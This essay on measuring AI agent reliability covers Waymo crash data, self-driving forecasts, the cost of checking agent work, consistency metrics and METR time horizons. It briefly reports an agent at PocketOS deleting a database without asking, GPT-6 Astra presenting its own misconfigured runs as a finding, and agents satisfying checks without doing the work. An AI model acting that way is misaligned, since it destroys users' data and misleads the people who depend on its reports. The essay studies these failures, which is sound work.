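Waymo's cars have now driven nearly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's example. The company's September report covered 271 million miles without a human driver, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). But that distance is enough only if nobody dies, and Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and several other vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, killing a man. This death counts because human death rates also include crashes that were someone else's fault.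 The distance needed rises to about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two.

Less severe crashes are already common enough to compare Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund.

| Source | Miles | What was counted | Difference from human drivers |
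|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to March 2026 | 221 million | Crashes with serious injury or worse | 94% fewer (47 fewer) |
| Waymo's September 2026 report, via Slashdot | 271 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer (841 fewer) |
| Insurance Institute, via TechSpot | About 50 million | Crashes | 68% fewer (1.28 against 4.06 per million miles) |

If 47 fewer serious crashes is a 94% reduction, human drivers would have had about 50 and Waymo had about three. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%, even before allowing for errors in the human benchmark. The figure for all injuries is based on many more crashes. Waymo had about 185, and human drivers would have had a little over 1,000.

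These results are good evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers where it operates, but they don't cover driving in general. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) points to Austin as an exception in the Insurance Institute's results. Crash counts can also mislead if they ignore distance driven. Enrico's *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but crashes per mile fell and most were minor.

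### Service in late 2026

After years of slow growth, Waymo is expanding quickly. It was in 14 cities at the start of September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In late October it added almost 250 square miles to its service areas in five places within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. Nearly half of the miles carried no passenger, so a robotaxi service can be expensive to run even when its cars drive well.

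Sceptics had a stronger case a year earlier. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* argued that Waymo would have deployed more cars if it had solved driving. Waymo had only about 2,000 commercial vehicles in August 2025, up from 600 five years before, although it had signed deals in 2018 for up to 82,000. Its expansion since then has weakened this argument, and the slow growth could also have been due to high costs or caution about safety.

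The essay's other main objection still holds. When a Waymo car is unsure which lane to take, it can stop and ask a remote worker, who can even draw a path for it. This form of checking takes little of the worker's time because the car asks for help only when it has trouble. It works only if the car can detect its own difficulties and stop safely while it waits. An agent that reliably asked for help whenever it needed it could likewise do without a check on every job, but the agent at PocketOS deleted the database without asking.

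### Four readings of the delay

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano made about a dozen even-odds bets that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He thought this had a 60% chance. By the deadline, only Phoenix clearly qualified. He decided that 30–40% would have been a better estimate, but that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. In 2023, he guessed that it would take another two and a half years for ten of the largest cities to have self-driving cars the public could hail, which turned out to be about right.

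Christiano concluded that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much larger than benchmark scores suggest. But he warned against assuming that reliability will hold back every other use of AI as much as it held back self-driving cars. Most driving is easy, and the job is largely to avoid mistakes in the rare difficult moments, whereas a programmer can stop, think and test the code before anyone depends on it.

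Alyssa Vance put more weight on how reliable people are. In a 2022 essay she pointed out that Americans have about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one death per ten billion decisions. Even top models for reading handwritten digits got about one in a thousand wrong. She argued that benchmarks measure average performance, while driving requires matching people's worst-case performance. This explains well why impressive models did not quickly become drivers. The size of the gap is less convincing, because other drivers brake and lanes are wider than cars, so most bad decisions on the road don't kill anyone. A fair comparison would count only a model's fatal errors.

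In 2019 Brooks used self-driving cars to argue that general AI was far off. He reasoned that an AI with human-level general intelligence should be able to drive, so it could not arrive before cars that can drive anywhere a person can. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project, expected driverless cars to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, and Brooks inferred that general AI would take at least that long. In a reply to a Tesla enthusiast, Brooks also made much the same point as Vance, that a system can perform well in the average case without handling the edge cases.

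Brooks was right about the near term. When Elon Musk was promising a million self-driving Teslas by 2020, Brooks predicted that there would be no truly driverless Tesla taxis at the end of that year. His longer-term argument is valid if "general" includes driving, but it has little bearing on agents, which can be very useful for desk work without being able to drive. It also depends on Urmson's dates, which described how long driverless cars would take to spread. Readers pointed out to Brooks that Urmson expected small deployments within five years.

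The journalist Timothy Lee was also sceptical, and his bet shows how much the judgement of a forecast depends on how its terms are defined. In 2010 his friend Ryan Avent thought that self-driving cars would be ready before Avent's infant daughter turned 16 in 2026, so she would never need to learn to drive. Lee doubted that consumers would have them before the 2030s. As National Review described it, they bet on whether the cars would be widely available to people without driving licences by 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the bet came due in March and that he won. Driverless cars were available in Phoenix by then, but most Americans still had no such service.

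All four are more useful for estimating when a technology will work than whether it will. Given the delay, forecasters should add years when they extrapolate from a good demonstration to unsupervised use in a dangerous job. They have much less reason to do so when someone can check the work before it is used.

### Programming with imperfect agents

Programmers had ways of catching mistakes long before they had agents, because people write faulty code too. Automated tests run a program and compare its results with the expected ones, usually with little effort. A colleague reads important changes before they go live. Version control keeps the earlier code, so a team can often undo a bad change in minutes. With these safeguards, an agent that fails often can still be well above the reliability the job requires. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that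 none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees, but an assistant whose work someone checks doesn't have to meet that standard.

Experienced programmers have become reluctant to work without AI. In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, began an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up software development. Developers had to do some tasks without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that many more developers than before refused to take part on those terms. METR's researchers think this probably made the measured benefit too small, since the most enthusiastic users stayed away. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also affected who signed up, and the time spent on each task was hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once.

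The refusals show that developers value the tools, but not that the tools save time. In METR's earlier experiment, with tools from the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone an AI model. Its researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's newer Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make the same script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

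This is one pilot on one task, and it compares two models with each other, so it cannot show how much either helps compared with working without a model. The task was also easy to check, since anyone can time a script. Still, the pilot measures how much of a person's time the job takes, which an agent's success rate leaves out. At a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, the better model cuts the cost of that time from $800 to $440. Improvements in agents can therefore be worth a lot well before anyone can safely leave them to do the job alone.

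Programming requires more reliability when the tests can miss important mistakes. Karpathy thinks that serious production code resembles driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Code can pass every test and look fine to a reviewer but still have a security hole. The low threshold applies only to mistakes that a check will find, so an agent that is good enough for a prototype may be far too unreliable for a bank's login page.

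### When checking stops working

The 25% threshold holds only if checking the agent's work costs $20. If checking costs $50, the agent needs a success rate of 55%, and at $80 it needs 85%. At $95, even a perfect agent saves nothing. Checking costs this much when the only way to verify an answer is to work it out again. For example, someone who wants to be sure that a summary of a long contract omits nothing important has to read the contract.

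METR's earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how high these costs can be. Its developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. If they had redone everything else by hand, the cost of a task relative to unaided work would have been

(agent cost + checking cost) ÷ human cost + (1 − 0.44) = 1.2

so prompting, waiting and checking would have taken about 64% as long as simply writing the code. Real work is messier than this, because developers also edited what they accepted. But the calculation shows how an agent can succeed quite often and still slow down an expert who knows the code well.

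Checks that miss errors are more dangerous. If a check catches a share d of the agent's failures, each failure costs on average

d × human cost + (1 − d) × loss per failure

and the required success rate becomes

1 − (human cost − agent cost − checking cost) ÷ average cost of a failure

With the figures from before, including the $10,000 loss:

| Failures the check catches | Required success rate |
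|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 99% | 62% |
| 95% | 87% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 50% | 98.5% |

A job requires more than twice the success rate if its reviewer misses one failure in a hundred than if the reviewer catches every failure. A reviewer who misses half the failures is barely better than having no reviewer.

People also tend to watch a system less carefully as it improves. Around 2013 Google let employees use a car that drove itself on motorways but needed them to be ready to take over. Cameras showed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. The company dropped the idea and concentrated on cars that would not need a driver's help. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was there to catch such failures, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that she had been looking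 at her phone.

This can cancel out an improvement in the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its reviewer, who sees mistakes every day, catches 95% of them. Errors then reach the customer on 0.5% of jobs. A new version succeeds 99% of the time, but the reviewer, who now rarely finds anything, starts skimming and catches only half of the mistakes. Errors still reach the customer on 0.5% of jobs, though the user may reasonably feel safer because the agent fails a tenth as often.

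Airports have the same problem with baggage screeners, who almost never see a real weapon. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert images of fake weapons to help keep screeners alert and measure how many they miss. A company that relies on people to check its agents could also slip known errors into the agents' work. Otherwise, it can only guess how many failures its checks catch.

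## Measuring how unreliable agents are now

A user who knows what success rate a job requires still has to find out whether an agent reaches it. The user can give the agent some tasks and count the correct results, but a single count doesn't show how consistent the agent is.

### Two agents that both succeed 90% of the time

Recall the two agents that both succeed on 90% of their attempts. One always fails the same tenth of its tasks, while the other has a 10% chance of failing on every attempt. To tell them apart, a tester can give them every task eight times and calculate two figures: pass@8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^8, the chance that all eight succeed. For the agent that fails at random,

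pass@8 = 1 − 0.1^8 ≈ 99.999999%

pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 43%

For the agent that always fails the same tasks, repetition changes nothing, so both figures are 90%.

That agent is much easier to deploy if its user can tell in advance which tasks it will fail. At the invented prices used earlier, an attempt costs $5, a person doing the job costs $100, and an uncaught mistake costs $10,000. The user can give the hard tenth to a person and leave the rest to the agent unchecked, at an average cost of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = $14.50 per job. The agent that fails at random would cost $1,005 per job unchecked, $1,000 of it for mistakes.

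The ranking reverses if the user can't recognise the hard tasks and has to check everything. The agent that fails at random can retry until it passes the check, which costs 25 ÷ 0.9 ≈ $28 per job. Retrying never helps the other agent, so a person has to redo a tenth of its work, and the cost per job is 25 + 0.1 × 100 = $35.

In general, pass@k is the more useful measure when someone can recognise a correct result, such as a program that passes thorough tests. When every attempt has consequences, such as a refund paid to a customer, pass^k matters more.

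Nobody knows an agent's true chance of success on a task, so testers estimate both figures from repeated attempts. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Suppose the agent succeeds five times out of six. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts, and five of them leave out the failure, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%, while pass@4 is 100%. (Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but that shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.) The tester then averages over all the tasks.

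### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Real models fall between these two imaginary agents. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four, each made up of an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model would succeed on all 16 attempts if it tried each question in a family four times.

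The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts, but got all 16 attempts right in only 86% of families on average. The last column below shows what the 16-attempt score would have been if every attempt had failed independently with the same probability.

| Model | One attempt | All 16 attempts | All 16, if failures were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
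| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

The models did much better than they would have if they had failed at random, so their mistakes must be concentrated on certain questions. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall to questions that a model failed on all six attempts, and half to questions that it sometimes got right.

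A user can learn to avoid questions that a model fails repeatedly, but these are hard to recognise in advance because the model often answers near-copies of them correctly. Among the 12 best models, most of the question families with any failures had only one troublesome question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed 78 of 108 attempts at that variant but only 11 attempts at the other three questions combined, so a user who had tried one of those three first would have had little warning.

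Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of the models they used during writing had failed, so the scores don't come from a fair sample of easy questions. A person working alone without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is below the best models' accuracy. If people's mistakes were random, someone that accurate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. This comparison is rough because nobody asked people the same question repeatedly, but it shows that perfect consistency is a demanding standard.

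People and models find different things hard. The people were most accurate on questions about images, while misread images caused 73% of the models' wrong answers. This helps people who have to check a model's reading of an image. The results are limited evidence about agents, because the models answered single questions without tools. An agent might do better if it could enlarge part of an image, and much worse if it had to read fifty images correctly in a row.

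### The Princeton study

The most thorough attempt to measure the reliability of agents themselves is *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton University study that tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An earlier draft covered 14 models and miscalculated how consistent the agents' results were. Readers spotted the mistake, and the version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning corrects it.

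The agents worked on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers, for example by changing bookings or issuing refunds. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times. Language models normally choose their words partly by chance, and the team turned this off where possible. Results still varied between runs, for reasons such as tiny rounding differences and changes in the load on the companies' servers.

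To score consistency, they take the share of runs in which an agent completed a given task and calculate

consistency = (2 × share of successes − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a given task scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Over many runs, an agent that fails the same tenth of tasks every time would score 1, and one that fails each task at random a tenth of the time would score 0.64.

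They also measured whether agents took similar steps each time, how much the cost varied, and several other properties:

| Property | How they tested it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome each time | Five runs of every task | Little |
| Coping with technical faults | Tools and logins failed with a 20% probability | Most models were already near the maximum |
| Coping with changed formats | Data and tools used different names and layouts | Most models were already near the maximum |
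| Coping with rewording | Five paraphrases of every instruction | Modest improvement, with large differences between models |
| Calibration | Agents rated their confidence after each task | Clear improvement |
| Telling right results from wrong | The same confidence ratings | Better on τ-bench, no better on GAIA |
| Obeying rules | A language model looked for violations | Markedly fewer violations |

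An agent can be well calibrated without its confidence ratings separating right results from wrong ones. If it says it is 90% confident after every task, and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help its user decide which results to check. To be useful for that, the ratings have to be lower on the tasks it got wrong. Newer models are better calibrated, but on GAIA their ratings are not noticeably better at separating right results from wrong ones, and those of some of the latest models are worse.

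Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, robustness and predictability into one overall score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so its runs differ more.

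They kept rule violations out of the overall score because an average would hide rare disasters. Their separate safety score is

safety = 1 − chance of a violation × average severity of violations

An agent that breaks a rule on 1% of tasks, each time as seriously as possible, scores 0.99. An agent with this high a score could still cause a failure as serious as the database incident at PocketOS.

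These findings deserve some weight, especially the contrast between what improved and what did not, because both come from the same agents and tasks. The small overall gain is harder to interpret. The researchers chose to weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally, and a score based mainly on calibration would have shown more progress. The two sets of tasks cover very little of what agents do. τ-bench had only 26 tasks after the researchers removed faulty ones, so each task counts for almost four percentage points. The researchers also ran each set with only one *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and relays its instructions to them, and a better scaffold might make the same model more dependable. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are several versions behind those of late 2026.

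### Would a high enough success rate settle the matter?

One objection to this approach is that unreliability will stop being a problem once agents are capable enough. Someone whose agent fails once in 100,000 jobs may not care whether it fails predictably.

The consistency formula gives this objection some support. For a given overall success rate, the lowest possible consistency occurs when failures are spread evenly over all the tasks:

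lowest consistency = (2 × success rate − 1)²

This is 0.64 at a success rate of 90%, 0.96 at 99% and 0.996 at 99.9%, so an agent can be highly inconsistent only if it still fails fairly often.

In the post that introduced their research, Rabanser and colleagues accept that a high enough success rate would make reliability "a non-issue". But they think agents working unsupervised on high-stakes tasks would need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that rate.

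The reply is convincing for such jobs, but many jobs have a lower threshold. In the example with a $10,000 loss per mistake, the threshold was just over 99% for an unchecked agent and 25% for a checked one. The Princeton scores also can't show whether agents are on track, because a small rise in an average of several properties does not show how quickly the failure rate is falling.

The objection fails completely for the severity of mistakes, because a higher success rate makes failures rarer but not less harmful. If an agent succeeds 99.9% of the time, its failures cost the user an average of $10 per job when each one does $10,000 of damage, but $1,000 per job when each one does $1 million. The user therefore still needs to know what the agent does when it fails.

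### A trial on real work

Agents do much worse on open-ended work judged by what an employer would accept. Six models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its employees when Hong tested them in November 2026 on work that Epoch's staff do. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leaders of Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* an October round in which six slightly older models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of experiments. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, along with roughly the information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

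*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Some of their mistakes were easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style.

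Meeting 65% of the requirements is very different from a success rate of 65%. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces of work if a person had submitted it. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each one. The chance that it meets all ten is

- at 65% each, 0.65^10 ≈ 1%
- at 95% each, 0.95^10 ≈ 60%

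An agent could therefore improve steadily for years while finishing almost no tasks, then suddenly start finishing most. This is a reason not to treat Epoch's result as evidence that agents are far from doing the work. But real requirements vary in difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met the easier ones, so the remaining 35% could take much longer.

Epoch also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable one on its first try. Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work, a small example of an agent becoming reliable enough for a job. Removing the task makes the remaining test harder, so future scores could understate progress, as stricter rules did for the Glidden tours.

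Eleven tasks at one organisation, with one attempt at each, can't show how consistent the models were or how they would do elsewhere. But a larger test on freelance work gave a similar result. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agents finished 16% of projects to a professional standard in July 2026, up from 2.5% eight months earlier. Part of this rise may come from a better scaffold, which let the agents operate graphical programs directly and had a second agent criticise each draft as a demanding client would before the first one revised it.

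Models from roughly the same period can answer 98% of easy questions correctly but finish only 16% of freelance projects, partly because longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. Neither figure is much use to an employer unless their tasks resemble the ones tested.

### Measuring an agent on one's own job

A small test on one's own work is often more informative than a published score. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher picked tasks from their own job, gave them to the best available agents and planned to repeat the test regularly. Readers can run a similar test as follows.

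1. **Take a random sample of recent jobs, exactly as they arrived.** It is tempting to choose clear ones and tidy them up. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes a set of work tasks whose reviewers made sure that the instructions and materials were complete. Real jobs often lack something. About a fifth of DEC's computer orders were incomplete, and a test that left them out would have missed one of XCON's main difficulties.

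2. **Write down what counts as acceptable, and have a second person check the answers.** Even well-known tests contain many errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a collection of very difficult questions, and *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would score about 84% on those. In τ-bench, earlier researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Once Rabanser and colleagues removed these, the agents' success rates rose and the agents also looked better calibrated, because they no longer lost marks for being confident and right.

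3. **Run the agent on a copy of the real systems, at least twice per task.** The copy should have no access to live data, which is where PocketOS's test version went wrong. A single run can't distinguish an agent that always fails the same tasks from one that fails at random, but a second run can. On 100 tasks, an agent that always fails the same tenth will get 90 right twice and ten wrong twice. One that fails at random will get about 81 right twice, one wrong twice, and 18 right only once.

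4. **Change the conditions in some of the runs.** Reword the instructions, rename a column in a spreadsheet, or make a tool fail. The rewording is particularly worth trying, since the agents in the Princeton study coped better with technical faults than with paraphrases.

5. **Record more than success or failure.** The tester needs to know how long each result took to check and repair, whether the agent was less confident when it was wrong, and what the worst mistake would have cost. It is worth reading some of the successes too, because agents occasionally satisfy a check without doing the work.

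6. **Compare the results with the required reliability.** This is also the time to decide which tasks to leave to a person and which results someone has to check.

The tester also has to decide whether to spend a limited budget on more tasks or on more runs of each. Suppose the budget covers 200 attempts, and the agent always fails the same tenth of its tasks. Trying 200 different tasks once each gives a success rate with a standard error of about two percentage points. Trying 40 tasks five times each raises it to almost five points, because every repeat gives the same result as the first run. If the agent instead failed a tenth of its attempts at random, the standard error would be about two points under either plan. A sensible compromise is to run most tasks twice and a few many more times.

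Errors in a benchmark's answer key matter more as agents improve. If 1% of the official answers are wrong, the benchmark can't distinguish an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9% of the time. At that level, most apparent failures may be mistakes in the test, so someone has to check each one by hand.

The tester should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. They should add new jobs but keep the old ones, including those the agent now does easily, because a new version can do worse on jobs the old one did well.

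## Reading the trend in the length of tasks agents complete

Testing an agent on one's own work shows how good it is today, but finding out how fast agents are improving requires testing many models over several years, on tasks that range from very easy to very hard. The longest record of this kind comes from METR, which measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%.

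### From timed experts to a single number

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps.

1. **Time people on the tasks.** The first collection had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Finding a bug in the input to a molecular simulation took nine minutes, writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run much faster took eight hours. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours.

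2. **Run the agent several times on each task.** METR now makes six runs per task. A program scores each one, and reviewers then look for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating.

3. **Fit a curve.** METR assumes that an agent's odds of success fall by the same factor each time the task doubles in length. If t is the human time and p the chance of success,

   ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β × log₂(H ÷ t)

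   The fit chooses H and β to match the agent's results as closely as possible.

4. **Read off the horizons.** At t = H the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so H is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.56 and predicts that GPT-5 would complete about 94% of five-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour ones.

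METR then plots each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon axis is logarithmic, so the points lie on a straight line if the horizon doubles at regular intervals from model to model.

### What the hours mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon describe how hard a task is for a person, measured by how long it takes them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects the common reading that the agent can work by itself for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running time is also a poor measure of ability, since a bad agent can run for many hours without making progress.

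Repeating a task doesn't make it longer either. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Its long tasks are things like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

A horizon doesn't show how consistent an agent is, either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

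The tasks in METR's chart are mainly technical ones that a newcomer can do from written instructions, and few jobs consist only of such tasks. The largest misreading of the chart is that it shows AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. People who share the chart often imply this, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### From seven months to under four

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They thought the main causes were that models had become more reliable and adapted better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. They also suspected that growth had sped up in 2024, but had few models to judge by.

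In January 2026, METR published a revised version with 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The overall doubling time hardly changed, but growth since 2023 looked faster because GPT-4's horizon came out lower on the new tasks and GPT-5's came out 55% higher.

| Published | Period covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
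| January 2026 | From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | From 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| January 2026 | From 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | Recent models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The rate depends heavily on the starting year. It also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old collection of tasks and 131 days on the new one, although the two collections shared most of their tasks.

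Time horizons soon grew faster than people who followed them closely had expected. On 14 January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called that forecast much too conservative. By then METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier.

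She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 could do most of the tasks in the collection, so its horizon depended on the few long ones. METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 longest tasks and had estimated the rest. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that the collection could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents affect the software business, follows METR in leaving such models out when it fits a trend. It also warns against mistaking the horizon for the time an agent works unattended.

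METR replaced the collection on 20 November 2026 with the version described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new version has much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

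The two figures roughly agree with the older data. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes to 40 hours takes 2.9 doublings. GPT-6 Astra came out at most 11 months after Opus 4.5, so the doubling time is at most about 3.8 months. This is a rough check, since "about a week" is imprecise and the tasks have changed, but it shows that the slowdown some people expected has not arrived. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January revision, predicted that growth would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already using a sizable fraction of their computing power for reinforcement learning. That period still has a year left.

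### Whether the 80% horizon has kept pace

A user who needs dependable results will care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one. Kwa and colleagues found that it was about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. These are METR's estimates for selected models:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | 2 seconds | 4.5 |
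| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | 10 seconds | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | 6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 14 |

The figures for GPT-4 and Opus 4.6 come from the revised collection and the others from the original one. METR later corrected an error in its fitting, which is why Cotra gives 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

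Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about 250-fold, doubling every 4.4 months. The 80% horizon nearly kept pace, growing about 100-fold and doubling every 5.2 months, so the improvement has not been limited to the 50% horizon.

The ratio of 14 for Opus 4.6 might be an early sign that the two horizons are separating, but it is weak evidence because the 50% horizon in that row is doubtful. If the true value were 5.3 hours, the bottom of Cotra's interval, the ratio would be an ordinary 5. The 80% horizon is easier to measure at present because it falls among tasks of about an hour, and METR has many of these and has timed people on most of them. It was therefore probably the better figure to follow while the 50% horizon was too long for METR's tasks to measure well.

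An agent that succeeds 80% of the time is far too unreliable for a job that requires 99% success without its work being checked. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, and measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

### An uneven ruler

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time. Their version predicted success better than the standard one on tasks they had held back from the fit.

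They found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for a model than tasks that take two. Outside that range, difficulty rises about as METR assumes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This could explain part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. The horizon rose from about five minutes for GPT-4o, released that May, to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and much of that increase fell within the easy stretch. But growth has stayed fast since models passed that stretch. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon on the revised tasks rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

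Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes the more general objection that nobody has a scale for measuring whether AI progress is speeding up or slowing down. Such a scale would need equal steps, like the degrees on a thermometer, so that each step represented the same amount of improvement. If hours of horizon were such a scale, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5.

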